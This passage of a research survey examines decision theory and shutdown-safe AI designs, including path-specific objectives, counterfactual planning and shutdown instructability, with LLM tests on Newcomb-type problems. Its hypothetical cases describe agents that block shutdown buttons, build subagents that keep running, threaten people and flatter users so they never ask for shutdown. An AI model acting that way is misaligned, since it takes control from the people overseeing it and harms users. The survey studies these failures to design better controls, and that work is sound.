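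Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts which of two cities you will visit and waits for you there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always takes the action it rates highest can't follow it. Bell and colleagues found in simulations that learners whose randomness fades slowly often do settle, but they also constructed a game in which even these learners can't settle.

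Designers therefore can't assume that an agent is causal just because reinforcement learning produced it. The theorem describes behaviour in the limit, in the training environment, and it doesn't cover the policy-gradient methods common in language-model training.

### Paying for bad news

The designers might instead try to choose a decision theory and instil it, but they would need a view about which theory is right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right to accuse evidential decision theory of managing the news but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for a reason unrelated to managing the news.

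In one case, captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he twice sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Each time it is red, he can pay $1 to make every later light red. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, but he knows he always responds to a red light the same way.

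Suppose that 100 of 200 prisoners get heads and 100 get tails. If none pays, 180 see a red light after tails and 20 after heads, so a red light means torture with probability 0.9. If they all pay, extra red lights bring the totals to 189 and 29, and the probability falls to 189/218 ≈ 0.87. An evidential decision theorist who cares far more about torture than money will pay for this reduction, even though half of the prisoners face torture either way. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse to pay.

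Evidential decision theorists may end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but in this case they end up poorer and no safer. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change the verdict, but they are sceptical of such requirements, which sometimes rule out every option. John's situation is also less unusual for software than for people. A software agent may run many times without memory, and an evidential agent that can tamper with its own warning signals could have a reason to add false alarms.

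The usual defence is that a well-informed agent has few such correlations left to exploit. Ellery Eells argued that people can feel their own desires before they act, and that this "tickle" already gives them whatever evidence the act would. Suppose the parasite influences petting only by creating an urge to pet, and an agent with the urge is infected with probability 0.8. Once it notices the urge, the agent values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and holding back at 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so it pets the kitten, as a causal agent would. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as imitating causal reasoning by conditioning on the common causes of act and outcome.

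The imitation has limits. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, objects that agents may be unable to observe their own beliefs and desires, may not know how these will lead to a choice, and may act without reflecting. The tickle doesn't help John either, because his evidence depends on what he actually chooses. Vassend adds everyday cases in which the best act doesn't influence the desired outcome, and argues that evidential decision theory can't represent the reasoning even after conditioning on the common causes. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, offers the modest defence that some plausible ways of deliberating do break the correlation between act and state. The practical difficulty for a designer is that somebody must know which background facts to hold fixed, and this takes much of the same causal knowledge that an intervention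 would.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that causal decision theory avoids many of evidential decision theory's mistakes but does badly on a broad class of problems like Newcomb's. Its advice can also change as you become more confident about what you will do. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, Death correctly predicts 90% of trips to Damascus and 60% of trips to Aleppo. Causal decision theory recommends Aleppo until you are more than 80% confident that you will go there, and then recommends Damascus. Gallow proposes a compromise in which an agent ignores news about how good the world already is but considers news about how much its act will improve things.

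### Tests on language models

These questions now matter in practice for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. In early work, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of test questions in 2024. They found that models which did better on general benchmarks were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes an informal test from 2025 in which all the models took one box.

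In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven leading models on Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. It then tested them on the *smoking lesion*, which has the same structure as the kitten problem, with a genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. One model declined to answer, and the other six chose to smoke. These answers fit functional decision theory better than simple evidential decision theory, but the models may just have learned the popular answer to each puzzle. The test used only a few prompts.

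A follow-up question reduced the million dollars to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. The author suggests that models which switch weren't reasoning from principle. That seems too harsh, because a consistent evidential decision theorist should switch too. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected value by evidential reasoning is about $991 for one box and about $1,010 for both. Grok calculated nearly the same figures and still took one box.

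A larger study, the University of Latvia thesis *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from large language models. About 84% of the models' preferences favoured evidential decision theory. But the models answered 93.8% of questions about evidential reasoning correctly and only 48.7% of those about causal reasoning, so part of the apparent preference may be due to a lack of skill at causal reasoning.

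Training can change these attitudes. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. The training compared each answer with others from the same group. In a large group where a fraction c cooperates, the average scores are

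cooperate: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

defect: 2c

Defectors always score 1 more than cooperators, so training reinforces defection, even though the group's average falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads. This agrees with the theorem about value-based learners, since mutual defection is the only ratifiable outcome.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions from the 2024 benchmark, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal and 2 moved the other way. When the model was asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, the answer was yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none. The researchers caution that developers are very unlikely to train on such games directly, that the pressure would be weaker and noisier in realistic settings, and that other training might easily reverse it. One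 reader who prefers functional decision theory thought that this theory should also recommend defection under this scoring, so the model may have generalized further than the training justified.

In the same experiment, two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory all 100 times they were asked for their preferred theory. An oracle that acted on that theory would accept the acausal bargain if it believed the other oracle shared its decision function. These answers are only stated opinions, though, and *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

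## Proposals for a single causal account

Most of the remedies in earlier sections have the agent calculate as though its choice made no difference to something it could affect, such as a button, a reward function or a reader's reaction. Farquhar and colleagues turned this approach into a general method, and Holtman did so separately. A general method could save designers from meeting the same loopholes in each new design, if it covers the earlier cases and they can carry it out.

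### One formula with different defaults

Farquhar and colleagues claim that path-specific objectives generalise six earlier proposals. In each, the agent maximises E[U(a, Z(ā))], the expected value of its action a when the delicate state Z is held at its default. The proposals differ in what they protect and in where the default comes from.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The machinery that delivers feedback | A second action drawn from the agent's current policy |
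| Counterfactual reward and uninfluenceable learning | The reward function | What it would be under a default policy |
| Frozen model of a user's preferences | The preferences | Their original value |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Its present value |
| Moving recommenders between groups of users | The users' preferences | Those of another group |
| Taylor and Olah's rule for ignoring a channel | The channel, such as a button | The value produced by a separately drawn action |

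The account fits current-reward-function optimisation well. Holding Z fixed throughout the calculation means that the agent's present reward function also governs its later choices, so the account matches only one of the design's two versions, the one in which the agent doesn't avoid the user who could correct it.

Decoupled approval fits the account less closely. The agent performs one action and gets feedback on another, and Farquhar and colleagues treat the performed action as the default. If tampering adds the same false bonus to every query, the bonus cancels out, as the formula implies.

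But this default is the agent's own current behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues say elsewhere that the default must not depend on the current policy for the standard proofs that training converges to apply. If tampering persuades the supervisor that tampering is good, an agent that already tampers often enough learns to do it more. With a default policy that never tampers, the supervisor would not be persuaded, and working would always score higher. Using current behaviour as the default does have a practical advantage, because the agent really performs the default action and Z(ā) can be observed instead of simulated.

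Moving recommenders between groups of users fits even less well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each recommender returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps and can benefit from having shaped that audience earlier, so the incentive is weaker but remains. The groups also grow less alike over time, whereas a proper default would start from the user's present state at every decision.

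The table includes neither counterfactual oracles nor utility indifference. The counterfactual oracle fits the formula well, with Z as the readers' reaction and an erased answer as the default. It is also an easy case to measure, because the only path the objective cuts starts with people reading the answer, and erasing the answer physically blocks that path. The default also has to erase any second oracle's answer, and the formula doesn't cover acausal bargains, which need no causal path.

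Only some versions of utility indifference fit this account. Carey and Everitt describe the rule that scores only intervened worlds as a path-specific objective, which cuts the path from the agent's first action to people's instruction. They use the same diagram for the 2015 design, with the instruction fixed at "continue". The example of the coin and the arm shows that the diagram does not always fit that design. The 2015 formula conditions on the button staying up, so it favours the arm, whereas holding the button up from outside would not. The diagram is right only when, for each first action, a press carries no information about how well things would have gone. Armstrong's original version meets that condition because a quantum event sets off the explosives.

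### Planning in an altered world

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a method that changes the world in which the agent plans and leaves the reward function unchanged. The method uses two diagrams.

The first diagram, the *learning world*, describes how the agent really operates. At each step, arrows run from the state of the world to the agent's action, and from both to the next state. Another node holds the agent's records, which grow with every step and influence its later actions. A learning system uses the records to produce a function, L, that predicts the next state from the present state and an action.

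The second diagram, the *planning world*, exists only inside the agent's computer. It starts from the present state, uses L to generate later states, and attaches a reward to each step. The agent finds the policy that earns the most reward in this world, performs that policy's first action in the real world, and then builds a new planning world from the new state. In ordinary planning, the planning world copies the real one as closely as L allows, but in counterfactual planning, the designers delete or redirect some of its arrows.

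For a shutdown button, the learning world has an extra node for the agent's mode, which is "go" or "stop". Pressing the button permanently changes the mode to "stop", and a stopped agent does nothing. The planning world has no such node, so people there can still press the button, but the agent keeps working. Suppose an agent has ten steps in which to make paperclips, at 10 per step, and expects people to press the button after the second step. It could spend the first step blocking the button.

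| Plan | Paperclips expected in the real world | Paperclips expected in the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 100 |
| Block the button first | 90 | 90 |

An ordinary planner blocks the button, but the counterfactual planner leaves it alone, makes 20 paperclips, and stops when people press it. It also has no reason to build the mechanical arm, because pressing the button in the planning world changes nothing and the coin still lands heads half the time.

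In Holtman's account, only the agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward, and the button in that world does not interfere with earning it. Holtman therefore argues that some people confuse two agents when they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to see that the button stands in the way of its reward and remove it.

A second design gives people a terminal for replacing the agent's reward function. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips now or type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An ordinary planner would fight for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the altered planning world, the arrows to every later reward start from the terminal's *present* signal, so an agent that types in the new function gains nothing and loses 10 paperclips. This is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. Holtman notes that an earlier agent of his,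 built by indifference methods with a complicated balancing term, behaves in exactly the same way. Some later forms of utility indifference therefore do belong to the family.

Counterfactual planning includes an oracle that plans as though its readers always see a blank screen, so it covers both designs missing from the table. The drawback of this breadth is that the method doesn't determine which changes to make. Holtman observes that designers can always make an agent indifferent to something by deleting all its rewards, but then the agent does nothing useful.

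It also doesn't remove every reason to interfere with the button. Holtman imagines an agent that threatens people into helping it produce paperclips. The threat is more likely to work if they can't reach the button, so the agent may block access to it. People in the planning world may also react to a button or terminal that doesn't work, which is the difficulty Taylor found in causal indifference.

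Subagents also remain a problem, since an agent has no reason to give them a button that has no effect in its planning world. Holtman adds an automatic stop that triggers when the agent's expected reward in the planning world exceeds a set limit. This expected reward measures the combined power of the agent and any subagents it plans to build, so the stop may trigger before the agent finishes the first one. If the limit is exceeded only after a subagent has started, the main agent stops but the subagent keeps running.

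### From leaving the button alone to leaving people in control

Carey and Everitt ask what a shutdown button has to achieve for the people who use it. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, a person either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision, after which it has either shut down completely, subagents included, or not. They define three properties:

- *Obedience*: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
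- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue would be worse for them in expectation.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave people no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

The first definition needs the intervention because an agent that would ignore a request could otherwise pass the test if nobody ever made one. Caution closes another loophole, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person wouldn't dare to switch it off.

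An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that people are vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent benefits people on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the agent's overall behavior is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth 0 or more on average. The definition still allows some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they benefit overall.

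Removing the incentive to block shutdown doesn't ensure vigilance. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both conditional and causal indifference fail. In an example with illustrative numbers, a chatbot's reward is the length of a conversation, which is 10 minutes normally and 11 if it flatters the user. Continuing is worth 1 to half the users and −4 to the others, and stopping is worth 0. Without flattery, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when continuing would hurt them. Flattery prevents half of the users who would be harmed from asking.

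If the designers score the chatbot with the request fixed at "continue", flattery earns 11 and honesty 10. With the request fixed at "stop", it stops either way. The chatbot therefore flatters. It always obeys a request and gains nothing by preventing one, yet the average value to users is

honesty: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

flattery: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.5.

The chatbot flatters people to make the conversation longer, and a side effect is that they don't ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt's theorem about causal indifference therefore has to assume that the agent's best policy ensures vigilance and caution. Causal indifference does improve on the 2015 design in one respect. It requires only that *some* first action leave the agent able to shut down, and the agent then has a reason to choose such an action and to avoid building subagents that ignore the button.

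Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three properties. This works by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires people's true utility function. Designers who had that function could simply have the agent maximise it, as they point out, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and penalties for large or irreversible effects. It is unclear whether any of these would make people vigilant enough.

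### Somebody has to choose the variables

All these methods start from a causal graph, and Farquhar and colleagues list finding that graph as one of the main obstacles. In a real setting, it may be unclear how to divide the world into variables, and deciding which variables are delicate is partly an ethical judgement.

Holtman's terminal shows how much can depend on the division. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal is also a physical object, and the agent might take it apart for scrap metal. Holtman advises putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. The reward has a similar ambiguity. Designers may draw a node for paperclips when the agent's reward depends on a number that a sensor sends to its computer. The agent can raise that number by making paperclips, altering the sensor or overwriting the computer's memory, and a diagram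 with only a node for paperclips leaves out the last two.

Even "shutdown" needs a definition, since cutting the power could be dangerous, or useless if the agent has handed its work to other agents. The value of a proof that the agent always reaches the node labelled "shutdown" depends on that definition.

### The effect has to be computable

Even with a correct causal graph, the sizes of the effects still have to be estimated. Experiments can't generally determine a path-specific effect beyond a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues obtained theirs from a simulator. Counterfactual planning uses a model, L, learned from ordinary experience. This may not avoid the problem, because the altered world may contain events that never occur in the real one. If pressing the stop button always stops the agent, its records contain no case in which people press the button and the agent carries on,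 so L's prediction of what those people would do next is a guess.

The records can also mislead L about the agent's own actions, because they show only what the agent did in each state. A predictor could fit them perfectly by inferring the hardware's next action from the state and ignoring the action the planner is evaluating. The planner would then get the same prediction for every plan. Holtman recommends random exploration, which breaks the link between state and action, along with a preference for simpler predictors. The same remedy made the barometer informative about the effect of moving its needle.

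The designs that are easiest to compute carry out the randomisation in the world, as the counterfactual oracle does with erasures and decoupled approval does with its second action. People can test obedience in the same way, by sending shutdown requests at random times and seeing whether the agent stops. A comparable experiment to measure caution would require somebody to decide first what people value.

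### A trained agent may optimise something else

The formulas describe an agent that maximises a stated objective in a stated model. Training produces a network that earned a high score, but its designers may not know what it learned. Several theorems narrow the possibilities by showing that a capable agent must have learned some model of its environment.

In the barometer example, a low reading makes a storm 69% likely on ordinary days and 20% likely if somebody has pushed the needle. An agent that is told which situation it is in, and forecasts well in both, must distinguish the needle's causes from its effects. Richens and Everitt (2024) generalise this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proving that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and that the model is exact if the agent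 is optimal. They recover the model by varying the mixture of changes and recording where the agent's decision switches. The theorem requires good performance under changes to every variable, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation", where mediation means that decisions do affect the environment.

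*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act. Suppose turning a key starts an engine 30% of the time. People tell the agent to commit to either "at most k starts" or "more than k starts", then turn the key ten times. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more, and people can infer from this switch that the probability is near 0.3. They can ask many such questions to extract a model of how every action changes the state. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

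This theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not have learned anything about how its actions change the world. Designs that make an agent short-sighted for safety may therefore fall outside the theorem's guarantee. The extracted model can also fail to determine the causal graph, because it may not show whether one variable causes another within the same time step.

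*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and perform well only on average. The guarantee is loose when performance is modest. With 100 attempts per question and an average shortfall of 5% from the best possible success rate, the bound on the average error in a probability is about 0.24, ignoring a term of order 1/n for n attempts. With 10,000 attempts and a shortfall of 0.5%, it falls to about 0.024. If the agent sees only part of its environment, it must still remember whatever it needs to make the tested predictions, but its behaviour no longer reveals the underlying probabilities.

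More importantly for these designs, Nayebi proves that the agent's choices reveal the effects of interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals. Even perfect performance doesn't determine what would have happened in the same case under two different actions. Path-specific objectives often require this information, as with the news site that needed one user's response to two headlines. A more capable agent may therefore give designers a better model but still leave the objective undefined.

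None of these theorems identifies the agent's goal. An accurate model of how people respond to a shutdown request is equally useful for respecting the request and for preventing it. Richens and colleagues add that the extracted model need not be one the agent uses for planning.

They do prove a variant that may help. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct, the same questions can be used to recover it. Designers could try this on an agent that is supposed to plan as though its button had no effect. Suppose people will press the button in five minutes, and the agent can choose a three-minute job with an 80% chance of success or a ten-minute job with a 95% chance if it keeps running. An agent that plans as though the button had no effect chooses the longer job and leaves the button alone. An agent that takes the button's real effect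 into account chooses the shorter job, or chooses the longer one and interferes with the button. The test is informative only if the agent plans the same way when nobody is testing it.
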